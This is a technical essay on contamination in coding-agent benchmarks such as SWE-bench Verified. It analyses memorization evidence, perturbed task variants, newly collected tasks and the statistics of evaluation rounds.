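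If memorization caused these drops, a model should lose more on the tasks it seems to remember than on the others. The 14.4-point drop for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite can't test this, because those runs covered only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to select code for a model to read, used a cruder measure of exposure, a repository's number of GitHub stars. The effect it studied correlated only weakly with star count (0.12). However, every repository in SWE-bench Verified is popular, so this check would miss memorization that affects them all. The paper calls for tasks newer than the model as the decisive test.

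### What 110 new tasks can rule out

Chen and colleagues drew the 110 tasks in their held-out control from SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting recent GitHub issues. GPT-5.4-mini, the only model they tested on these tasks, solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the edits. The formula gives (46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 points, which is the whole drop on SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues conclude that the edits remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder to solve.

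Nineteen successes are too few to support that conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. If added difficulty had caused that whole loss, a proportional drop from a score of 17.27% would be only about 4 points, or four to five tasks.

A control of this size could easily miss such a drop. Suppose each task was run once per condition and the results changed on twelve tasks, six in each direction. The standard error would be √12 / 110, or about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 6. Averaging three runs, as in the main experiment, would narrow the interval somewhat.

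The conclusion also depends on whether the drops are measured in points or relative to the original scores. If the drop on SWE-bench Verified had a standard error of 2 points, the 11.2-point difference would be about three standard errors from zero. In relative terms, the difference between losing 24% and losing nothing would be little more than one standard error. The relative comparison is probably fairer here, because an edit that makes a fixed share of solvable tasks fail lowers the score by fewer points when the original score is low.

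If about 11% of tasks change result, as in this example, detecting a 4-point drop would take roughly 500 held-out tasks. Using new tasks that the agent can usually solve would require fewer tasks. An agent that solves 77 of 110 would lose about 18 of them at the same rate, which would be easy to detect.

The number of actions the agent took is better evidence for Chen and colleagues' view. The four edits raised GPT-5.4-mini's average from 11.3 to 19.8 on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 15.8 to 17.1 on the new tasks. The model took fewer actions on the SWE-bench Verified repositories until the edits disguised them, which suggests that it was using information from its training. Among the new tasks, too, the number of actions rose most in popular, long-established repositories. But such repositories also tend to be large, and finding a file in a large repository takes longer when the names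 are unhelpful.

### Names that mislead

Renaming can remove meaning as well as familiarity. `QuerySet` suggests the results of a database query, even to a programmer who has never used Django, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests bookkeeping. Some other replacements, such as `render_%s_label` for `get_%s_display`, are fairer.

Renaming can lower scores even on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code, where there is no fix to remember. Chen and colleagues found that, on 144 questions about three repositories, renaming alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.35 to 66.40 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.97 to 72.52. GPT-5.4-mini's drop could be because the new names were less familiar or because they were less informative.

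The held-out control is too small to rule out a moderate effect from misleading names, although in principle it could detect such an effect, since misleading names should also lower scores on new tasks. A clearer test would rename both old and new tasks in two ways, once with informative synonyms (`LookupResults` for `QuerySet`) and once with misleading names. If only the misleading names lower scores, the likely cause is lost meaning. If the synonyms also lower scores on old tasks but not on new ones, the cause is more likely familiarity.

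Renaming may also fail to hide a familiar repository. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tests whether models can restore meaningful names to code that has lost them. It uses recently created repositories because a model might recognise older code and recall the original names. If an agent recognises a repository despite the renaming, the score drop will understate how much the agent relies on memory.

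### Recall, knowledge of a solution and familiarity

A model may have learned three kinds of information about an old task from its training data. It may be able to reproduce the fix itself, down to the wording of a comment. It may be able to describe the solution but not reproduce the code. Or it may have learned the repository well without having been trained on the issue or its fix.

OpenAI gives an example of prior knowledge of the solution. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that such a parameter had been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", the kind of detail found in Django's release notes. This task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Removing the original fix from the training data would not have removed this knowledge of the parameter.

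Familiarity with a codebase is harder to classify as memorization. An experienced Django developer knows which file handles logins, and an agent that works on Django should use the same knowledge. But that knowledge makes the score a misleading predictor of performance on a company's private code.

### Asking models what they remember

A recall probe tests what a model can say about a task without seeing the repository. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 could see the fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the models too much information.

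All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 supplied the exact condition that a fix added to Django's login code when given the task's ID and part of its one-line summary. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the new text pattern and line numbers of another fix from little more than the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models saw these tasks in training, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks are affected.

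The same probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark because of broken tasks, not contamination.

Chen and colleagues measured how often models recalled details of benchmark tasks. Experts divided each issue into pieces and revealed them one round at a time, from general to specific. The model also saw the task's ID but no code. The experts counted only correct details that weren't yet in the prompt, and classified each as a file or name, part of the repair's logic, or an actual line of the fix or its tests. Each model showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled lines of the fix or its tests on more than 18%.

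The lower figure is more convincing. A model that knows Django can often guess which file an issue concerns, so many of the other cases may reflect general knowledge of Django rather than memorization of the issue. Running the probe on issues filed after the model's release would show how often such guesses succeed.

An agent that can recall a fix when asked may not rely on it when solving the task. To study the solving itself, Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine SWE-bench Verified tasks in five separate sessions each. On two Django tasks, the model wrote an identical patch every time, with no analysis and in less than six seconds. Those patches applied cleanly and passed the tests, although the model hadn't seen the repository.

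On the task whose comment Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted, Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the problem each time and wrote varied patches. It may still have remembered something about the fix, but it didn't simply copy the fix. On a fourth task, it wrote nearly identical patches that didn't resemble the reference fix and always failed to apply. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence of recall, and nine tasks are too few to estimate how common these patterns are.

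### Recalled file paths

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only an issue's text and the repository's name, and asked which file needed repair. They compared six sets of tasks, two of which contain C# tasks and refactoring tasks. These are averages over the models for the other four, calculated from the values in their charts:

| Source of the issues | Tasks | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues that mention no path or import |
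|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Recent issues in the same repositories | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular repositories | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The best model, OpenAI's o3, named the right file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. It also did so for 59% of the recent issues and 55% of those from the other repositories, so much of the ability to guess a path must come from general knowledge of popular projects and clues in the text.

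The 17-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and recent issues in the same repositories is more informative, because familiarity with a repository should help with both. Clearer issue texts can't explain much of the gap, since models still average 63.5% on the rest of SWE-bench, which was never screened for clarity. Two likely causes are that the models have seen the particular issues and that they know the older layout of these repositories better than the current one.

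Liang and colleagues also infer that models are biased towards SWE-bench's repositories, but the last two rows offer little support for this. Models did no better on recent issues in those repositories than on issues in projects such as NumPy and pandas. Most of the recent issues are newer than SWE-bench but may not be newer than the models, so they aren't a strict held-out control. If some were in the training data, the true gap is larger.

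### Measuring overlap with the reference code

Another approach is to measure how much of a model's code matches the reference. Liang and colleagues removed the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's code also occur in the fixed function (a token is roughly a word or symbol). The share for Claude 4 Opus was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on recent issues in the same repositories, and 13.9% on other popular repositories. OpenAI's o3-mini matched only 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so copying differs greatly between models.

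Most of a repaired function is identical to the faulty version, so a model's output can match it through memorization of the repository rather than of the fix. Liang and colleagues therefore subtract the output's overlap with the faulty version from its overlap with the repaired one. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the repaired code, but only by a few percentage points. On the recent issues, most models' output was closer to the faulty code.

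In another test, the models saw only the code before each change and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks. Some changes are only a line long and easy to guess, and this test had no newer tasks for comparison, so the figure is an upper limit on how often the model recalled the fix.

Developers also screen for memorized tasks before they publish scores. *Benchmark Contamination* summarizes the method described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude-based auditor compares each patch with the reference patch and estimates the probability of memorization. The auditor gives weight to copied code and distinctive comments, and discounts overlap that any competent solver would produce.

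*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic excluded the flagged tasks from the main coding scores of Claude Opus 4.7. Such screening catches copied text but not a known solution written in different words. It may also remove easy tasks whose fixes have one obvious form, which can lower the score even if no memorized answers were removed. For a fair comparison, a task flagged for one model should be excluded for all of them.

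The expected overlap between a passing solution and the reference depends on the task. Raghavendra and colleagues measured overlap in their own benchmark as the number of added lines the two shared, divided by the number of distinct added lines in the two combined. On refactoring tasks, which often specify the interface, overlap averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, which mostly leave names and structure open, it averaged 0.08 to 0.11.

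They see no clear sign of memorization in these figures. But an average can't rule out copying. If a fifth of the refactoring solutions were exact copies and the others averaged 0.39, the mean would still be 0.51.

Copying the reference doesn't guarantee success either. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building a whole program from a written specification, in an empty folder and without network access. It measures overlap as the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also occur in the public repository behind the task. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks and reached about 98% on at least one. Eight of the other ten models never exceeded 50%.

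The three Claude models solved high-overlap tasks about as often as other tasks, with differences of −0.6, +9.6 and +5.3 points. Claude Opus 5 had only 25 high-overlap tasks, so its 9.6-point gain is about one standard error, and a sizeable benefit from overlap remains possible. The high-overlap tasks may also have been harder to begin with.

Another reason not to apply this result to SWE-bench is that its tests come from the same pull request as the fix, so a correctly recalled fix will normally pass them. Ding and colleagues wrote new specifications and tests, so remembered code may not do what their task requires.

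### Which edits weaken which kind of memory

| Edit | Recall of the exact fix | Knowledge of the solution | Familiarity with the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the issue | Mostly remains | Remains | Remains |
| Renaming throughout | Old text no longer fits | Remains, but is harder to apply | Weakened most |
| Reordering or rewriting code near the bug | Old text may no longer fit | Remains | Weakened a little |
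| Changing what the fix must do | Gives a wrong answer | Gives a wrong answer | Remains |

Rewording the issue probably had little effect on the score because the agent could still see the project's name, its files and the faulty code. Recall also doesn't require the original wording, since GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the summary and a task ID. Few successes may also have depended on a recalled fix, and the rewording experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. An unchanged score after a paraphrase is therefore no evidence that a benchmark is free of contamination.

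Renaming mainly tests whether an agent can find the relevant code without familiar names. An agent that remembers the idea behind a fix can still apply it once it finds that code. No meaning-preserving edit can fully remove this advantage, because the variant has the same correct behaviour as the original.

To test whether an agent already knows the solution, a builder has to change what counts as correct. The login fix that GPT-5.2 recalled makes Django return early when the username or password is missing. A variant could require an error message instead, with new tests to match, so an agent that submits the remembered fix would fail. This edit could also make the task harder, so the builder should make similar changes to some held-out tasks and check that they don't become harder.

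## Issuing new variants for each evaluation round

A published variant can enter a later model's training data, just as its source task did. A builder who evaluates agents repeatedly therefore needs new variants for each round and a way to tell whether a change in score comes from the agent or the variants.

### The steps of a round

The order of the steps matters most, because nobody can prepare for variants that don't exist yet. The K Prize, a coding contest, applied this idea to newly collected tasks. Konwinski (2024), in *Konwinski Prize*, objected that SWE-bench publishes its test set, which allows entrants to train on it. His contest therefore collected its GitHub issues only after the deadline. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, reports that 616 teams had entered by then. For perturbed variants, a round could run as follows:

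1. Freeze the generator, including its source tasks, edit types and checks. Publish a checksum of the files, so that outsiders can later confirm that nothing changed.
2. Close submissions, and record each agent's model version, scaffold, prompt and step limit.
3. Draw new random seeds from a source that nobody could have predicted, such as a public lottery result on a date named in advance.
4. Generate the variants and put them through the generator's usual checks before any submitted agent runs.
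5. Run every agent on the same variants, the same number of times. Separate draws would add differences in difficulty to the differences between agents.
6. Rerun the anchor tasks, a fixed set that stays identical from round to round.
7. Publish the variants with the results and never score them again, or keep them private for one more round.

If anyone finds a fault in a variant after step 5, the builder should remove that variant for every agent, not only for those that failed it.

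Entrants to the K Prize had to submit open models, which the organisers could run themselves. Most commercial models run on their developer's servers, so the developer receives every task during the evaluation. Unless the developer agrees not to keep that data, the builder should treat a variant as exposed after its first run, even if nobody has published it.

### Why 1,000 renamed copies contain one fix

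New seeds stop an agent from storing the answers to particular variants. They don't remove what it knows about the source task. Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds up to and including the thirtieth day, but its code refuses them on that day. A generator renames everything in the repository and produces 1,000 copies of the bug:

| Copy | Faulty line | Repaired line |
|---|---|---|
| Source task | `return days_since_delivery < refund_limit` | `return days_since_delivery <= refund_limit` |
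| 1 | `return span_from_arrival < rebate_cap` | `return span_from_arrival <= rebate_cap` |
| 1,000 | `return gap_after_receipt < repayment_bound` | `return gap_after_receipt <= repayment_bound` |

A patch stored as text from one copy won't apply to another. But an agent that remembers that the comparison should include the last day can repair every copy once it finds the function. If it repairs 950 of 1,000 copies, the usual formula gives a score of 95% with a standard error of 0.7 points. That score measures how reliably the agent repairs this bug under different names. The whole set counts as only one task when estimating the agent's ability to repair other bugs.

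*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether updating a benchmark protects it from models that have seen the original. The researchers used five question-answering benchmarks and ten models that had passed three contamination tests, then deliberately contaminated the models. Mild contamination meant training once on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples, and intensive contamination meant training three times on the benchmark alone. The researchers then updated the questions in 20 ways, including substituting synonyms, translating the text, reordering answer choices and writing new questions based on the old ones.

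Their measure of contamination resistance is the share of updated questions on which a model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after contamination. Suppose a model answers only questions 1 and 2 of five correctly before contamination, and only questions 4 and 5 afterwards. It scores 40% both times, but only question 3 has the same result, so the resistance is 20%. A second measure, fidelity, compares the uncontaminated model's results on the original and updated questions to check that the updated questions still test the same thing.

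None of the 20 methods had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. The first standard is demanding, since a method that helped on four benchmarks would still fail it. The study also didn't include agents, whose results vary so much between identical runs that both measures would look poor even without contamination. Anyone repeating the experiment with agents should first measure this variation. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that new variants remove the effects of contamination.

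### Learning the generator's habits

An agent can also overfit to the generator by learning how it usually edits tasks. If a pop-up's close button is always in the same corner, a model trained on many variants can learn to click there without looking for the button. If a code generator always inserts double negations, the model can learn to delete them. Its scores would then rise on every new draw, although it might do no better with other kinds of edits.

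Some evidence suggests that training on perturbed environments carries over to edits the generator never makes. In AgentRobustBench, the model Zhou and colleagues trained on edited tools closed about 27% of the gap on runtime errors absent from its training. In TimeWarp, an agent trained on five site designs did almost as well on a sixth. Both studies used small models, and the first result may reflect only a greater tendency to retry. Neither study trained an agent on one generator's code edits and tested it on another's, which is the experiment a builder of coding variants would need.

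To check whether an agent's score depends on knowing the generator, a builder can reserve a few edit types that no earlier round has used. Suppose a new agent scores 70% with the familiar edits and 58% with the reserved ones, while an older agent, released before the generator existed, scores 66% and 64%. The new agent's score drops by 12 points and the older one's by 2, so about 10 points of the new agent's familiar-edit score probably come from knowing the generator. This assumes that the reserved edits are equally hard for both agents. A reserved type stops being new after one published round, so the builder needs unused types for later rounds.

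### Collecting new tasks instead

If an issue was first reported after a model's training cutoff, its fix can't be in the model's training data. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) was an early attempt to use this. It collected issues from November 2023 to August 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models it tested. GPT-4 in the SWE-agent scaffold solved 0.55% of them, too few to be useful for comparing agents.

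Two later projects automated task collection, which is slow by hand because every task needs a working copy of the software as it was at the time. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline from the cloud company Nebius, and *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's, SWE-bench-Live.

| | SWE-rebench | SWE-bench-Live |
|---|---|---|
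| Source of issues | Python repositories with permissive licences | Python repositories with more than 1,000 GitHub stars |
| First release | 21,336 tasks, with 294 chosen for the benchmark | 1,319 tasks |
| Installing the software | A model reads the project's files and writes up to three sets of instructions | An agent works in a container until the project's tests run |
| Dating | Compares issue and pull-request dates with each model's release date | Accepts only issues created since January 2024 |
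| Updates | Monthly at first, then larger batches from May 2026 | 50 issues a month from September 2025 |

Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests. Filters, such as requiring new or changed tests and edits to no more than 15 files, reduced these to 153,400. Automatic installation worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. The remaining tasks then went through the same test check that SWE-bench uses.

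A fine-tuned model also labels each task for clarity, difficulty and test quality, but these labels are a weak substitute for human review. On 413 validation examples, the clarity label was right 79% of the time, compared with 80% for always choosing the more common label. The test quality label was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. New tasks can therefore have the same kinds of faults that reviewers removed from SWE-bench Verified.

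SWE-bench-Live limits its package installer to versions that existed when developers wrote the code, since newer ones often break it. Tasks can still stop working, so Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* page recommends running the reference fix three times before an evaluation and leaving out tasks on which it fails. Builders should do the same with anchor tasks.

A task's date rules out contamination only for models trained before the task appeared. SWE-rebench marks a result in red if it includes tasks older than the model's release. This rule is strict, because training data usually ends some months before release. SWE-bench-Live keeps its Lite and Verified subsets frozen so that scores remain comparable, but as with any fixed benchmark, newer models may have been trained on the tasks. Microsoft warns that Claude 4.5 may have been trained on their solutions, because its training data extends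 to July 2025.

Both projects have since grown. The *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 public tasks as of June 2026, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the collection to 20 programming languages. SWE-bench-Live added other languages and Windows tasks in 2026.

### Scores on tasks from before and after a model's release

If contamination raised scores much, models should do better on tasks that predate them. Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April. Four models released in 2024, before any of these tasks existed, averaged 9.6% on the January tasks and 11.4% on the later ones, so the later tasks were probably slightly easier. Nine configurations of models released after 1 March averaged 13.8% on both sets, missing the older models' gain of about 2 points. Contamination would produce a gap in this direction, but with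 so few tasks it could easily be chance. Only GPT-4.1 clearly declined, from 31.1% to 26.7%.

Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 give a stronger hint. On SWE-bench Verified, the March 2025 version scored 39.7% and the December 2024 version scored 35.2%. On the March and April tasks, the newer version scored 21.3% and the older one 21.9%. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, but that affects both versions, so it can't easily explain why the newer one's advantage disappeared. The newer version may have learned more about SWE-bench's tasks or repositories, though other changes in its training could have the same effect.

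The largest gap is the hardest to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run in the OpenHands scaffold, solved 43.20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of those in SWE-bench-Live. They suggest that agents may have overfitted to SWE-bench. But the model came out in February 2025, so most of SWE-bench-Live's tasks also predate it, and its success rate on SWE-bench-Live changed little from quarter to quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. The 24-point gap therefore doesn't simply reflect a difference between old and new tasks.

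The agent's familiarity with the repositories doesn't explain much of the gap either. It solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from SWE-bench's own repositories and 18.89% of the tasks from other repositories, a difference that could be sampling error. Memory of particular fixes and differences in difficulty may both contribute. The agent solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed at least three files or more than 100 lines, so even a moderate difference in the typical size of fixes could produce a large gap.

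The first K Prize results have the same problem. *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* reports a top score of 7.5%, compared with 75% on SWE-bench Verified at the time. Konwinski was not sure whether contamination or harder issues caused the gap.

Regeneration avoids this uncertainty because each variant keeps its source task, but the variant also keeps that task's limits. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page, now archived, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% and the next two models above 96%. Renamed copies of those tasks would leave little room to rank the best agents. New tasks can be harder, although Chen and colleagues object that such collections are small and cover too few types of issue.

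The two methods work well together. A builder can regenerate variants of established tasks each round and add perturbed new tasks as a held-out control. For example, SchrodingerRepo can draw new names for every run, and Chen and colleagues took their held-out control from SWE-rebench.

### Adjusting for a harder round

Suppose a developer's agent scores 60% in round one and its updated version scores 55% in round two. An unchanged reference agent falls from 50% to 46%. The adjusted fall is

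(60 − 55) − (50 − 46) = 1 point.

Four of the five lost points seem to come from harder variants. The adjustment assumes that the new variants lower both agents' scores by the same number of points and that nothing else about the reference agent's runs has changed.

The first part of the assumption may not hold. If the harder variants instead remove the same share of each agent's successes, the reference agent has kept 46/50, or 92%, of its score. The expected score for the developer's agent is then 60 × 0.92 = 55.2%, so the adjusted fall is only 0.2 points. The two methods differ more when the reference agent is much weaker than the agent under test, so the builder should choose reference agents that score close to the agent under test.

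The adjusted change also combines the errors in four scores. If each agent's change between rounds has an independent standard error of 3 points, the adjusted change has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a fall of 1 point could easily be due to chance.

A new round can shift the scores of unchanged models by different amounts, as happened on SWE-rebench's leaderboard. Between the January and February 2026 tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking rose 13.6 points, from 43.8% to 57.4%, and Kimi K2.5 rose 20.6 points, from 37.9% to 58.5%. Measured against K2 Thinking, K2.5 appears to have improved by 7 points, though neither model changed. The organisers had also changed the rules between rounds. They removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit, and began describing functions that the tests call by name. Any of these changes could help one model more than another. Averaging over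 several reference agents would reduce the effect of such differences, but keeping the rules fixed for both rounds would be better.

Anchor tasks help distinguish a change in the variants from a change in the testing conditions. If the reference agent's score falls by 4 points on the new variants but stays level on the anchors, the variants are probably harder. If it falls by 4 points on both, the likely cause is something that affects every task, such as a slower server, an altered grader or an unannounced update to the model. The anchor set has to be large enough to detect a fall of that size. With 50 anchors and five runs of each, the change in score between rounds has a standard error of up to 4.5 points from random variation between runs.

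Anchors also let the builder compare agents that never took part in the same round. This matters because reference models disappear, and SWE-rebench retired ten models from its leaderboard in March 2026 alone. A model with downloadable weights is a safer reference than one its developer can change or withdraw.

Because anchors stay the same, they slowly become contaminated. *LiveBench* (2024), a question-answering benchmark, replaces about a sixth of its questions in each update and the whole set in roughly six months. A builder who replaces anchors at that rate still has five-sixths of them to connect each round to the one before. If a new agent does unusually well on the oldest anchors compared with the newest, it may have seen the oldest ones before.

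### Public or private generators, and how often to refresh

A public generator lets outsiders find faulty rules and confirm that the builder didn't pick a seed that suits one agent. But developers can also train on its output, and even DigiWorld's 3.2 million configurations come from only 387 templates. A private generator is harder to train on, but readers have to trust its owner, and a developer with inside access has an unfair advantage.

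The best compromise is probably for the builder to publish the checksum before the round but keep the newest edit types secret until the results are out. The builder then releases everything and adds new edit types for the next round. The organisation that runs the evaluation should not have its own agent in the ranking.

Frequent refreshes are less useful if each round is small. SWE-rebench's February 2026 round had 57 tasks. For an agent that solves 60% of them, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 6.5 points. The leaderboard's published errors, such as 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, cover only variation between repeated runs. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the next update combined March, April and part of May into 110 tasks, which reduces the error to about 4.7 points. Consecutive rounds of regenerated variants share their source tasks, so the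 choice of tasks adds much less noise to comparisons between rounds.

Running the evaluation also costs money. The February leaderboard lists 34 models and agents. If each attempted every task five times and the published costs are averages per run, the model calls cost about $6,700. Reviewing the variants, rerunning reference agents and maintaining the containers cost extra. Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench* notes that these workloads quickly become too large for a single machine.

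Each part of the suite can therefore have its own schedule. With templates and rules, new seeds take almost no work, so every round should have them. New edit types take more work and are worth adding when scores on familiar edits rise faster than scores on reserved ones. New source tasks take the most work, and the builder needs them once the best agents solve nearly all the old tasks or can state the fixes for them without seeing the code.
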